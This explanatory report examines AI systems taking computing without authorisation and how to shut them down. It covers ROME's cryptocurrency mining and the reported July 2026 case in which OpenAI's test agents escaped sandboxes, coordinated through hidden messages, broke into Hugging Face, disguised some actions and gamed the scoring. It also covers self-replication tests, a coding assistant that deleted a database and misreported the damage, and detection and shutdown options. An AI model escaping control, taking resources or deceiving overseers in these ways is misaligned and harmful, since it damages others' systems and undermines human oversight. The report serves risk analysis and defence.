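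Repairing faults without AI depends more on people's skills. Microsoft engineers who develop Azure SRE Agent wrote that they now "rarely start with dashboards or manual log queries" and ask the agent first. In one investigation, the agent traced a problem to a single code change and submitted two fixes. Their account is good evidence that their habits have changed, but not that they have forgotten how to investigate faults themselves. They also have an unusually strong reason to use the agent, since it is their own product.

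A company also cannot return to manual work quickly if it no longer employs enough people who know its systems. Amazon cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026, according to Roytburg, though these totals do not show how many of the workers maintained data centres. Techzine reported that several engineers blamed the cuts for an increase in urgent incidents, which Amazon disputes.

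An agent may also hold knowledge that staff have not written down. AWS's agent records how a customer's systems connect and which tools work best. Customers can export its map of their systems, and keeping a recent copy elsewhere would protect them from losing it the way South Korea's government lost its inventory of systems in the Daejeon fire.

The October 2025 AWS outage took ChatGPT offline, according to the Financial Times. An AI operations agent could fail in the same way, just when staff most needed it, if its model, login service or network connection depended on the cloud it was supposed to repair.

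Operators could test how well their staff would cope without the agent by switching it off during practice faults and comparing repair times with those of a similar team that still had it. The practice should include a full restart as well as single faults.

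## What happens when AI systems take computing they were not given?

In two well-documented cases, AI agents used computing without authorisation. An agent called ROME diverted chips from its own training to mine cryptocurrency. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into parts of the company's research infrastructure and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. People discovered both cases, although OpenAI missed or misjudged warning signs for almost eight weeks. There appears to be no public case of an AI system running a copy of itself on outside computers without permission, but models have done this in tests.

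### ROME's cryptocurrency mining

ROME is an AI model with about 30 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers. A team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba trained it to write software and do other computer tasks. During reinforcement learning, ROME attempted tasks in sandboxes, which are isolated environments meant to contain an agent's actions.

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes how Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers early one morning. Some of the traffic looked like attempts to reach other machines on the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers perform calculations to earn digital coins.

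The team first suspected an outside intruder or a badly configured network. But the violations recurred at irregular times across several training runs, so the engineers compared the alert times with their training records. The suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which ROME was running code, and the engineers found from the logs that the agent had started those actions itself.

In one episode, ROME opened a connection to an outside computer, which could have let someone control the training machine remotely. It also used some of the GPUs to mine cryptocurrency, which slowed the training and raised its cost. In its account, the team doesn't say how many GPUs ROME diverted, for how long, or whether the mining earned anything.

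The team calls these actions "instrumental side effects" of reinforcement learning. "Instrumental" usually describes a step that helps with some other goal, and more computing or wider access could well help an agent finish a task. Mining is harder to explain this way, because coins are useful only to an agent that can spend them, and the team found that no task required mining. ROME might instead have been repeating patterns from its training material, which included many examples of people working at a command line. The account includes none of the agent's reasoning, which might have helped show which explanation is right.

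The case shows the value of a safeguard outside the training software. The sandboxes limited network access and the usual measures of training progress gave no warning, but the cloud's firewall raised an alert. Afterwards the team built practice tasks with hidden security traps and trained the model on examples of safe solutions.

### The OpenAI incident of July 2026

Hugging Face hosts models and data for AI developers. OpenAI's agents broke into it while taking ExploitGym, a test of whether an agent can turn a software flaw into a working attack. Some of the agents used GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent and did not intend to release. The agents were supposed to work separately, without internet access.

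Their sandboxes shared an internal store of software packages. Agents found flaws in the store that let them reach the internet, and they also used it to leave messages for one another. OpenAI's technical report gives this sequence:

- **May:** Agents in training runs began leaving notes in the store. On 26 May some reached the internet through it. An OpenAI team noticed messages and forbidden internet access at around that time.
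- **26 June to 5 July:** Agents had administrator access to the store. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. The agents' activity crashed the store on 4 July, and OpenAI took it offline the next day.
- **7 and 8 July:** OpenAI resumed its security tests with a rebuilt store. Within about a day, agents had reached the internet again and set up a new message board.
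- **11 to 13 July:** Agents broke into Hugging Face, which disclosed the intrusion on 16 July.
- **19 July:** Agents took control of a group of machines in OpenAI's research environment, and a monitoring tool raised the alarm.
- **20 July:** OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion, informed the company and began shutting down the test.

Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI recognised its own models' involvement, according to The Decoder.

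#### How many agents took part?

OpenAI allowed outside researchers to examine the agents' records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, of which about 1,200 used the message board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent assigned hundreds of tasks to others, so the attack was much better organised than 700 agents making the same mistake separately.

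METR tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and took no payment from OpenAI for this work beyond free use of its models. Its inquiry still had limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on often unreliable AI tools to read the records, and allowed OpenAI to remove non-public information. They did not investigate the break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, so the public evidence of it comes from OpenAI. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) notes that OpenAI has still not disclosed everything.

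#### What computing did they gain?

At Hugging Face, the agents ran commands on 41 "workers", programs that process datasets on the company's servers. They gained full control of at least one server and administrator-level access to a cluster, a group of machines that one control system manages. In a second cluster they started a program of their own. They went from a single worker to this wider access in less than 13 hours.

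The agents ran their first known command on a Hugging Face worker on the afternoon of 11 July and were still using the company's systems on 13 July, so they could use its computing for roughly two days. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder. The agents also ran code in a program that another organisation was hosting at Modal, a cloud company.

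Agents inside OpenAI had administrator access to the package store for about nine days in June and July. On 19 July they gained full control of a cluster and reached credentials for other internal services. OpenAI's staff began removing the agents in the first hours of 20 July.

The agents used Hugging Face's machines to search for data and credentials. OpenAI's report doesn't describe any agent copying its model onto those machines. The models kept running on chips that OpenAI controlled, so OpenAI could have stopped the agents without Hugging Face's help if it had known what they were doing.

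#### How did it end?

The attack on Hugging Face faded before OpenAI knew about it. Many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and the message board became much quieter late on 13 July. Hugging Face was also responding by then, and replaced some of the stolen credentials.

On 20 July OpenAI's staff shut down six programs the agents had started, deleted 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and closed 311 storage areas they had used for messages. Staff also blocked ExploitGym from running. By 23 July they had reported shutting down all work that used the research model's family, but on 29 July they found another version of the model still in use. When OpenAI published its report in August, it was still developing faster ways to stop such runs.

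OpenAI believes that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly in their written reasoning. However, such an alert would have helped only if staff had acted on it, and they let the test continue after a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June.

### Were the agents just doing their jobs?

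Several commentators thought "rogue" was the wrong word for this behaviour. "Was this really running amok? No," Alan Woodward, a visiting professor, told Scientific American. Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology, saw it as an odd but rational plan for completing an assigned task. ExploitGym's creators had already noticed that agents often succeed by exploiting a different flaw from the one they are given.

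The test itself supports this reading. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and some of these are probably impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. According to OpenAI, persistent agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to cheat. Earlier training had made this more likely by rewarding some similar cheating.

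OpenAI and METR differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI thinks they were looking for solutions. METR found that, within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce correct answers, but they expected the scoring software to check how they had obtained those answers. It concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. As far as METR could tell, there was no such check, so the agents could have cheated without attacking anyone.

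The cases at Anthropic look even more like misunderstandings. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models had entered the live systems of outside organisations. Claude's instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but someone had left the connection open by mistake.

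The companies also have reasons to dramatise such events. An expert quoted by Live Science advised readers to separate the technical evidence from the marketing, since AI companies benefit from appearing highly capable and responsible. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, Klonick (2026) argues that self-serving hype pushes regulators towards the wrong fixes.

These objections are good reasons to doubt that the agents rebelled or wanted freedom, but they are less reassuring about the risk to other people's computers. METR found that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their task. Hugging Face had to repair the same damage whether the agents wanted a high score or something worse. ROME is also harder to fit into this account, because mining did nothing for its assigned tasks.

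People found the agents in both cases, but the record would not include cases that nobody found. The OpenAI agents were fairly easy to trace once staff looked. They tried to deceive the automated scoring much more than they tried to deceive people. METR found that about 7 per cent of the transcripts it assessed contained some successfully disguised actions, all on a small scale. OpenAI reports that the attempts it saw did not alter the logs its monitors read.

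### Four kinds of unauthorised activity

News reports often described the July incident as an escape, a word that could mean several things. An agent can break into another company while its model stays on the developer's chips, as happened at Hugging Face. It can also leave a test environment without taking control of any outside computer. The table separates four kinds of activity that have different consequences for anyone trying to stop them.

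| Activity | Has it happened outside a planned test of that ability? | Who could stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving a test or training environment | Yes: ROME, the OpenAI agents and Claude | The developer, by stopping the run |
| Entering someone else's system | Yes: the OpenAI agents and Claude | The developer or the system's owner |
| Running unnoticed on the developer's own computing | Partly: ROME's mining and the programs that OpenAI's agents started | The developer, after finding it |
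| Running independently on outside computing | No public case | The owner of each machine, but not the developer |

Researchers call the last two rogue deployments. Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* distinguishes a model running on outside hardware from one running inside its developer's data centre. The developer has no control over a model on outside hardware. A hidden model inside the data centre is easier to switch off, but it may have access to faster chips, company secrets and the systems that train its successors.

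ROME and the OpenAI agents came close to a rogue deployment inside the developer's data centre. In both cases, staff had started the agents and knew they were running, but did not know everything the agents were using the computers for. Neither team has reported a separate, hidden copy of a model.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had the means, motive and opportunity to set up a rogue deployment. METR concluded that they plausibly had all three for a small deployment, but could not have made one that would survive serious efforts to remove it. It expected that to change substantially within months. The report was not a full audit, because the companies could withdraw without explanation before it appeared. The July incident fits the assessment fairly well, since the agents created accounts and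 programs without permission but lost them within hours of a serious search.

The podcaster Robert Wiblin suggests that an agent might take more computing because developers limit how much it can use on each task. An agent that is about to run out could finish the job, and earn approval, by taking more. Larger allowances might not solve the problem, though. OpenAI gave some of its agents a far larger allowance for reasoning than its customers get, and those that reasoned for longer were more likely to join the message board.

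To run independently on outside computing, a model would have to copy itself to other machines and keep those copies running.

### Can a model copy itself?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a test called *RepliBench* to measure the skills this would take. It divides them into four areas: obtaining computing and money, copying a model's weights (its trained parameters) out of where they are stored, installing them on new machines, and staying there for a long time. The test has 86 tasks in 20 groups. In one group, an agent has to copy itself to another machine in a network, and that copy has to do the same.

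In April 2025, AISI reported that the best model had a better than 50 per cent chance of success in 15 of the 20 groups, or 9 of the 20 counting only the hardest versions. Success here means succeeding at least once in ten attempts. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds on average once in 15 attempts has about a 50 per cent chance of at least one success in ten. A rate of one in 15 is good enough for an agent that can fail without consequences, but on a real network each failure might alert someone.

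When AISI repeated the tests in the third quarter of 2025, the five best models were good at obtaining computing and money, and weaker at installing copies and keeping access to the machines. AISI cautioned that even a perfect score would not prove that a model could replicate in the real world, or that it would try to. These are the newest RepliBench results AISI has published, and they are more than a year old.

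Palisade Research has since demonstrated the copying step. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), an AI agent broke into a test machine, transferred its weights and started a working copy. The copy then did the same on another machine, and the chain continued across three machines. In earlier experiments, researchers had given the agent access to the new machine, so it did not have to break in.

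The team also tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which broke in and installed a model in 81 per cent of attempts. It installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model that anyone can download. To install a copy of Opus instead, an agent would first have to steal the weights from Anthropic.

Palisade's agents attacked test machines, but the July incident showed that agents can also break into a company's live systems. OpenAI says its agents used Hugging Face users' credentials, which were already exposed online, and flaws they found in Hugging Face's systems. Installing a model there and keeping it running would have been a further step.

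### What would one copy cost?

A copy needs chips with enough memory to hold its weights. If each parameter takes two bytes, the Qwen model in Palisade's experiment needs about 244 gigabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes, so a server with eight of them has 640, which leaves plenty of room for the calculations. The yearly cost of renting such a server is:

**Number of chips × price per chip-hour × 8,760 hours**

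Renting eight chips costs about $140,000 a year at $2 per chip-hour and about $210,000 at $3. These prices are only a guide, since rental rates change with demand, contract length and chip type.

The size of the model matters as much. A 30-billion-parameter model like ROME would need about 60 gigabytes of memory and could fit on one H100, for roughly $18,000 to $26,000 a year at the same prices. A trillion-parameter model would need 1,000 gigabytes even at one byte per parameter, which would take two eight-chip servers at $280,000 to $420,000 a year. One copy of a model can usually work on many tasks at once, so a single server could support a group of agents.

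An AI system that rented its own computing would have to keep earning enough to pay for it. Mining cryptocurrency is unlikely to cover the rent, because if mining paid better than renting out AI chips, the chips' owners would do it themselves. The AI could sell its work, but it would compete with companies that run similar models on cheaper, larger computer systems.

Whoever steals computing can use it without paying until somebody notices. ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* describes how human thieves used METR's account with an AI provider for three weeks. METR missed the theft because its own experiments regularly use large amounts of AI. At the prices above, $600,000 would rent an eight-chip server for about three to four years. But the thieves were using models on the provider's machines, so the provider could have ended their access by cancelling a single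 key.

A hidden copy inside a large AI data centre might be harder to spot. Eight H100s provide about one part in 184,000 of the computing at Colossus 2, the largest site in the earlier table, and their electricity use would be too small to notice in the site's total. To find the copy, staff would need accurate records of which programs are running on which chips, who started them and why.

### How long could it keep going?

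An AI system that spreads over many machines can survive the discovery of any one copy. It lasts only if each copy installs, on average, at least one replacement before the machine's owner finds it. Suppose a copy survives for three weeks and tries to take over one new machine each week. If a quarter of its attempts succeed, it leaves 0.75 replacements on average and the copies gradually die out. If half succeed, it leaves 1.5 and they multiply.

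The success rate outside a laboratory would probably be much lower than 81 per cent, because most servers have no AI chips and cannot run a large model at a useful speed. The machines that can are expensive, so their owners have a strong reason to notice when they slow down. Copying 244 gigabytes takes about half an hour over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, which gives network monitoring another chance to detect the attempt. Weak security could still leave some suitable machines exposed, and a system might avoid detection by using them lightly.

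No published test has measured how long a copy would survive against people actively looking for it. The OpenAI agents provide only indirect evidence, since most of them stopped when their test runs ended, although their access remained. Earlier agents had left key material and code in the package store. On 19 July, agents using a different model found them and made themselves administrators again, because the package store still accepted credentials made with the stolen key.

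## Why would an AI system's hold on computing matter in a crisis?

When OpenAI shut down its agents in July 2026, it seems to have lost little more than research time. The decision would have been much harder if the same machines had held hospital records or the agents had been running a bank's payments. No such crisis has happened, and the case for expecting one rests on arguments, simulations and some evidence from ordinary outages.

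Researchers use "loss of control" to describe when the people responsible for an AI system can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop it. The system's hold on computing could make this worse in four ways: it could run more copies of itself, share machines with essential services, operate those services, or occupy computers that responders need. Each depends on different facts and calls for a different precaution.

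### More copies, working faster

A model with more chips can run more copies of itself and so do more work at once. If an eight-chip server can run 20 agents, one per cent of the chips at Colossus 2 would be enough for about 37,000. By comparison, about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. A company's security team could not add people nearly as fast as the model could add agents.

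This argument assumes that a shortage of computing limits the system and that copies can divide the work. Copies can split up a search of thousands of networks for a weakness, but not the task of persuading one official to hand over a password. If a tenth of a job has to happen in sequence, even unlimited copies can finish it at most ten times faster. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) also note in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that extra resources may be irrelevant to a particular task. The argument is therefore strongest for cyberattacks and weaker for anything that has to wait for people, factories or deliveries. Limiting how much computing one system can use would help in the cases where the argument applies.

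### Shared machines and control software

If an AI system shares computing with essential services, people could do harm by stopping it. This requires three things to be true:

- the system runs on machines or control software that essential services also use;
- people cannot stop it without stopping those services;
- the services have no working backup elsewhere.

A cloud provider can normally delete one customer's machine without affecting the others, even those in the same building. The danger to other customers is greater if the AI system has broken into the control plane, or if staff cannot tell which machines it is using, because the provider might then have to shut down everything it could have reached. Operators made a similar choice after the Daejeon fire, when they switched off hundreds of undamaged systems as a precaution.

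### Nobody left to run the service

A hospital could keep its records far from any AI data centre and still rely on an AI agent to manage them. Removing the agent would be dangerous if the hospital had no older software to fall back on and no staff who still knew how to do the work. Backup machines would not help, because the hospital would have no one who could run them.

Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an organisation can keep legal authority over a system and physical access to it, yet find it hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, calls the extreme form of this "slow capture", in which people gradually lose, over years, the skills and oversight they would need to take back control.

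A hospital could lose its AI system even if its own copy was working safely. If a developer had to withdraw a model because some copies had become dangerous, every customer would lose it at once. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, warns that a kill switch could disrupt daily work around the world and advises organisations to plan for it.

This is probably the least urgent of the four concerns today, since older software could still take over most of the routine work that AI does in data centres. It could quickly become more urgent if companies cut the staff who know how to run their systems or never let them practise without the AI.

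### Responders need computers too

Responders have to read logs, trace connections, contact other organisations and restore damaged systems. If they do this work on the computing they need to shut down, they could lose their tools when they shut it down. The same problem arises if the AI system has taken over that computing or can read their messages.

Ordinary outages are good evidence for this. AWS engineers had to repair some of their own tools during the Virginia outage, and South Korea's government lost its inventory of systems in the fire. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how a communications failure can slow the emergency response, which in turn prolongs the failure.

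Responders may also need AI, as METR's investigators did to read the records of the OpenAI incident. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) considers measures as extreme as shutting down the internet. Vermeer warns that crippling computing, telecommunications and power could backfire if people needed them to fight whatever part of the AI system survived. A small reserve of separate computers, with copies of the main tools and records, would be cheap compared with such measures.

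### People could use the same hold to coerce

A government, company or criminal could exploit all of this with an AI system that does as it is told. They could use the computing to launch a larger cyberattack, or threaten to withdraw a service that a hospital cannot do without. A government might hesitate to cut off their AI system if it shared machines with that hospital.

Some defences would work against both rogue AI and people who misuse AI. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes using an emergency shutdown to stop either a data centre that runs a rogue AI or an AI that a malicious person is using for a large cyberattack. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a post on an online forum, argues that defences able to stop a superintelligent AI from doing harm would also protect against a state or company using an obedient one.

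A company that owns its computers has no need to break in, so there may be no intrusion for a security team to detect. But people can negotiate with its managers or take them to court. A government could also use the power to shut down a data centre to coerce a company it disliked. Backups protect against all of these threats, because a hospital that can manage for a month without a service has little reason to give in.

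### When is a shutdown worth its cost?

Shutting down computing that essential services use will cause some harm for certain, in order to prevent a larger harm that may never happen. If the aim is to keep the expected loss as small as possible, a shutdown is worthwhile when:

**Probability of catastrophe × share of the harm prevented × loss > cost of lost services**

A shutdown is the better choice when the probability of a catastrophe is above the break-even probability, which is the cost of the shutdown divided by the loss it would prevent if the catastrophe occurred. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, a shutdown would prevent half of that, and the lost services would cost $15 billion. The break-even probability is 15 ÷ (0.5 × 1,000), or 3 per cent. If essential services ran on separate machines and the shutdown cost only $3 billion, it would fall to 0.6 per cent. These figures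 are invented, and the table shows how much the result depends on them.

| Situation | Loss | Share prevented | Cost of shutdown | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared machines | $1 trillion | 50% | $15 billion | 3% |
| Separate machines | $1 trillion | 50% | $3 billion | 0.6% |
| Shared machines, late shutdown | $1 trillion | 20% | $15 billion | 7.5% |
| Shared machines, slow restart | $1 trillion | 50% | $45 billion | 9% |
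| Shared machines, larger catastrophe | $10 trillion | 50% | $15 billion | 0.3% |

Gruetzemacher proposes a similar rule without the probabilities: officials should use a measure only when the damage from the incident is roughly as large as the damage the measure would cause. The mildest measures affect at most one data centre. The next level includes shutting down cloud regions or parts of the network, and the most drastic includes cutting off electricity. Gruetzemacher expects few cases in between, because an AI system that has spread beyond one data centre has probably spread to many, so the damage caused by responding could jump.

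A calculation in dollars suits only some emergencies. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "bounded" loss of control, which people can contain, perhaps at great cost, from "strict" loss of control, such as human extinction. If officials price extinction at $100 trillion, the break-even probability is 0.03 per cent, so the formula can justify a shutdown based on a rumour. Nobody can estimate the chance of an unprecedented event that precisely. The cost of a shutdown is also hard to express in dollars, because it has to include patients who die when their hospital loses its records.

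#### When experts disagree

Suppose three equally trusted advisers put the probability of catastrophe at 0.1, 1 and 10 per cent. Under the formula, their average of 3.7 per cent is high enough to justify a $15 billion shutdown, even though two of them think the risk is too low to justify it. If the shutdown cost $3 billion, two of them would support it. Separation can therefore make agreement easier without anyone changing their mind about the danger.

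False alarms would be common under this rule. If officials acted every time the probability was exactly 3 per cent, about 32 of every 33 shutdowns would be unnecessary. The policy's expected benefits would still equal its expected harms, but few governments would stay in power after a second or third mistake. Gruetzemacher similarly argues that leaders are more likely to act when they know the country can withstand the shutdown.

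#### When waiting brings better information

Officials will usually want to investigate before they act. Suppose they put the probability that the danger is real at 4 per cent, and that they could find out for certain in one day. The delay would reduce the share of harm they can prevent from 50 to 20 per cent. The table shows the expected benefit of each choice, after subtracting the cost of any shutdown.

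| Cost of shutdown | Act now | Wait a day, then act only if the danger is real |
|---|---|---|
| $15 billion | $5 billion | $7.4 billion |
| $3 billion | $17 billion | $7.9 billion |

It is better to wait before the expensive shutdown, because the investigation would probably save $15 billion, but to carry out the cheap one first and investigate afterwards. Real investigations are slower and less certain, which makes waiting less attractive. OpenAI, for example, took about nine days to connect its own agents with the break-in at Hugging Face.

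Officials could also try a brief pause. Gruetzemacher compares this to the automatic halts that stop share trading when prices fall too fast, which are easy to reset after a false alarm. A pause does little harm only if services restart quickly, and the services at Daejeon did not. If the AI system is actively resisting, Gruetzemacher advises keeping each measure in place until people have confirmed that the threat is gone, so the harm from the pause would keep growing while they checked.

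Separation and backups would also help in smaller accidents. As Jackson argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026), AI accidents may become routine as companies add agents to complicated systems whose parts depend closely on one another. Countries that recover well would then keep more of the benefits of AI. This is a good reason to pay for backups even if a trillion-dollar catastrophe is very unlikely.

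### What warning signs would officials have?

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a February paper for the Institute for Security and Technology, adapted a method that intelligence agencies use to watch for attacks. They separate "indicators", the behaviours to watch for, from "indications", the evidence that those behaviours are occurring. They propose seven indicators:

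- **Scheming:** secretly pursuing a different goal while appearing to cooperate.
- **Manipulation:** exploiting vulnerable users or influencing the people in charge.
- **Deception:** creating false beliefs through lies or omissions.
- **Self-preservation:** avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement.
- **Unauthorised resource acquisition:** obtaining computing, access or other outside help without permission.
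- **Goal misgeneralisation:** learning a goal that works in training but leads to the wrong behaviour elsewhere.
- **Drift:** gradually becoming less reliable or less safe during use.

Taking computing without permission is probably the easiest of these to observe from outside the model. The paper suggests looking for unexpected network connections, unusual requests for permissions and attempts to copy data out. Alibaba Cloud's firewall caught ROME through signs like these. Scheming is much harder to spot, because a system that schemes well looks cooperative.

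Deception could also slow the response to an emergency. The paper describes a coding assistant that deleted a company's live database in 2025, despite instructions not to change anything. It then created more than 4,000 false user records and wrongly told its user that the deletion was irreversible, which delayed the recovery. Responders who rely on an AI system's account of its actions could lose hours in the same way.

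#### How much should one warning count?

A warning sign is most useful if it is common in real emergencies and rare otherwise. Suppose 1 in 1,000 suspicious cases is a real emergency, and a sign appears in 80 per cent of real emergencies and 2 per cent of harmless cases. Among 100,000 cases, the sign would appear in 80 real emergencies and 1,998 harmless cases. The chance that a case with the sign is a real emergency is therefore 80 ÷ 2,078, or 3.8 per cent.

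This chance is just high enough to justify the $15 billion shutdown, even though 96 per cent of the warnings are false. If the sign appeared in 3 per cent of harmless cases instead of 2, the chance that a warning was real would fall to 2.6 per cent, which would not justify the shutdown. A $3 billion shutdown would be justified in both cases. Nobody has measured these rates for real AI systems, so officials considering an expensive shutdown would have to make a very close decision using poor data.

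#### The warning levels

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also propose warning levels from 0 (normal operation) to 5 (an emergency in which control has failed and harm is widespread). At level 1, the behaviour appears only in research or tests. Level 4 includes widespread incidents, deliberate concealment and measurable harm. The scale marks a threshold beyond which only destructive measures could restore safety.

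The July 2026 incident shows how hard the levels would be to apply. It began in a test, which suggests level 1, but the agents harmed another company and some disguised their actions, which suggests level 4. The level descriptions join many criteria with "and/or", so two careful officials could assign different levels to the same incident. The levels are more useful for organising a discussion than for deciding when to shut a system down.

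The paper acknowledges other limits. New abilities could cause a loss of control in ways nobody is watching for, and AI systems could act faster than people can respond. By level 4, dangerous systems may already be in wide use. The paper takes no position on the current level.

### RAND's exercise with a rogue AI

RAND ran a two-hour exercise four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025, to test how American officials and analysts might handle such an emergency (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). In each run, 11 to 14 participants played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. Of the 50 people who took part, 17 were current or former government officials, including seven at the most senior level, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

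The exercise had two stages:

1. A huge cyberattack hits vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible.
2. A week later, participants learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and have begun taking over factories. Their motives are unknown.

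#### Where the participants disagreed

In the first stage, the best response depended on who was responsible. Participants said that an attack by China would be an act of war, and that the United States would need to discourage China from moving against Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, the United States would instead need to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks. Participants did not think the United States could do both, and a wrong guess about the cause could start a war.

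Participants in two of the runs also disagreed about the public's role. Some wanted civilians to help, perhaps by destroying dangerous robots and other machines. Others feared that people would destroy equipment the country needed to recover.

Participants in all four runs wanted to shut down the systems most at risk, but doubted that the government could do this selectively. They did not know which infrastructure was most vulnerable, so they used the government's general list of critical sectors. They also expected emergency measures to have serious social and economic effects. They could not estimate these effects or the probability of catastrophe, both of which the formula requires.

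#### What they wanted to have ready

Participants looked for "no-regret" measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. One was to isolate data centres that the attackers might have compromised. This would be sensible for a site that only trains AI models. But if the site also hosted a hospital's records, a false alarm could needlessly cut the hospital off from them, so officials can call isolation "no-regret" only where they already know what else a data centre does.

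Participants also wanted backups for finance, food and health care, and a way to talk to China about a rogue AI. Those in one run pointed out that the AI agents would probably have compromised ordinary telecommunications, so responders would need a separate, trusted system. In every run, at least some participants thought that defending against AI attacks would require more AI. These requests support the argument that responders need their own computing.

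The exercise is weak evidence of how likely such an attack is, because RAND wrote the agents' success into the scenario. It is better evidence of what information experienced people would want but be unable to get. Some of that information, such as a list of which essential services run in which data centres, would be useful in any large outage.

### Are AI sites separate enough already?

The largest AI sites are mostly separate buildings with their own chips and power connections, so switching off a site that only trains models would probably not stop a hospital's database or a bank's payments. The argument about shared machines is therefore much weaker for the sites people worry about most, and shutting one down would cost much less than the $15 billion in the example.

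This argument is less convincing for models in everyday use, because developers also run them on general clouds. Even a separate building may share logins, networks or control software with an ordinary cloud, and Microsoft has not explained how much its AI sites do. A cloud company could find out by disconnecting an AI site during a planned test and recording which other services failed.

Separation also doesn't address the other concerns. An AI system in an isolated building can still run thousands of copies of itself if it has a network connection. A hospital that depends on a model will lose access to it when the building shuts down, even if the hospital's own records are stored far away.

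### Could essential services simply move?

Some customers could move their services elsewhere if a data centre shut down. Careem moved its services out of the Gulf region overnight after the drone strikes, and customers with copies already running elsewhere can do the same. A shutdown may disrupt their services for only a few hours.

Moving is much harder without preparation, as many of AWS's customers in the UAE found. A sudden shutdown of several regions would send far more customers looking for spare machines at once. Officials could reduce the problem by giving notice, but that might also give the AI system time to act.

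An AI model may be able to move between data centres. If its developer runs copies in several, closing one will not stop the model. Officials would have to stop every copy while keeping hospitals' backup systems running.

### People still hold the switches

There appears to be no public case of an AI system preventing people from cutting the power to its computers. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* describes shutdown as relatively straightforward if the AI is confined to data centres. This is a strong objection to the idea that an AI system becomes unstoppable just by using a lot of computing.

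A shutdown switch is useful only if someone knows they need it, and for much of July 2026 OpenAI did not know it needed one. A switch also does not make the shutdown itself less harmful. If a hospital has no backup, a shutdown puts its patients in the same danger however easy the switch is to reach.

The people who want to shut down an AI system in a crisis may not be the ones with the access to do it. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that American officials could not lawfully cut the power to an escaped AI system quickly. Officials might also struggle to find its computers, and in two recent events on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. These problems matter much less if the company that owns the computers agrees to turn them off, since it needs no court order to do so.

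## Can the computing an AI runs on be switched off in time?

A company can probably stop an AI system on its own computers within about an hour of detecting a problem, if its staff take the warning seriously and know which programs to stop. OpenAI has built a system that cuts off a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to do so. Nobody has a comparable method for stopping an AI system that has copied itself to many companies' machines in several countries.

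### Six ways to stop a workload

The table lists six ways to stop a program or service, from the narrowest to the broadest. Apart from OpenAI's 35 seconds, the times are rough estimates for staff who are ready to act and already know what to stop.

| Method | Who can do it | How fast | What else stops | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End the program | The AI developer, or whoever runs the program | Seconds; up to 35 seconds for OpenAI's research models | Little, except unsaved work | Other copies keep running, or the cloud's software restarts the program |
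| Withdraw its credentials | The developer, or the owner of the system it is using | Seconds to hours | Other programs that share the credentials | The AI has other credentials or can create new ones |
| Suspend the account | The cloud provider | Minutes | The customer's other services in that account | The AI also uses other accounts or providers |
| Isolate the network | The developer, the cloud provider or the site's network staff | Minutes | Services that need the same connection, perhaps including remote access for staff | Staff miss a connection, or the AI does harm inside the isolated area |
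| Cut power to a hall | The building owner | Minutes, with staff on site | Every customer's machines in the hall | Batteries or a second supply keep the machines on |
| Close the site | The building owner | Minutes in an emergency, hours if staff save data first | Everything in the building, and services elsewhere that depend on it | Generators keep the site running, or the AI has copies elsewhere |

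The narrow methods do the least harm but need the best information. To end a program, staff have to know which program it is, but to cut the power they only need to know which hall it is running in. A company that has lost track of an AI system might therefore have to use a broad method where a narrow one would have worked.

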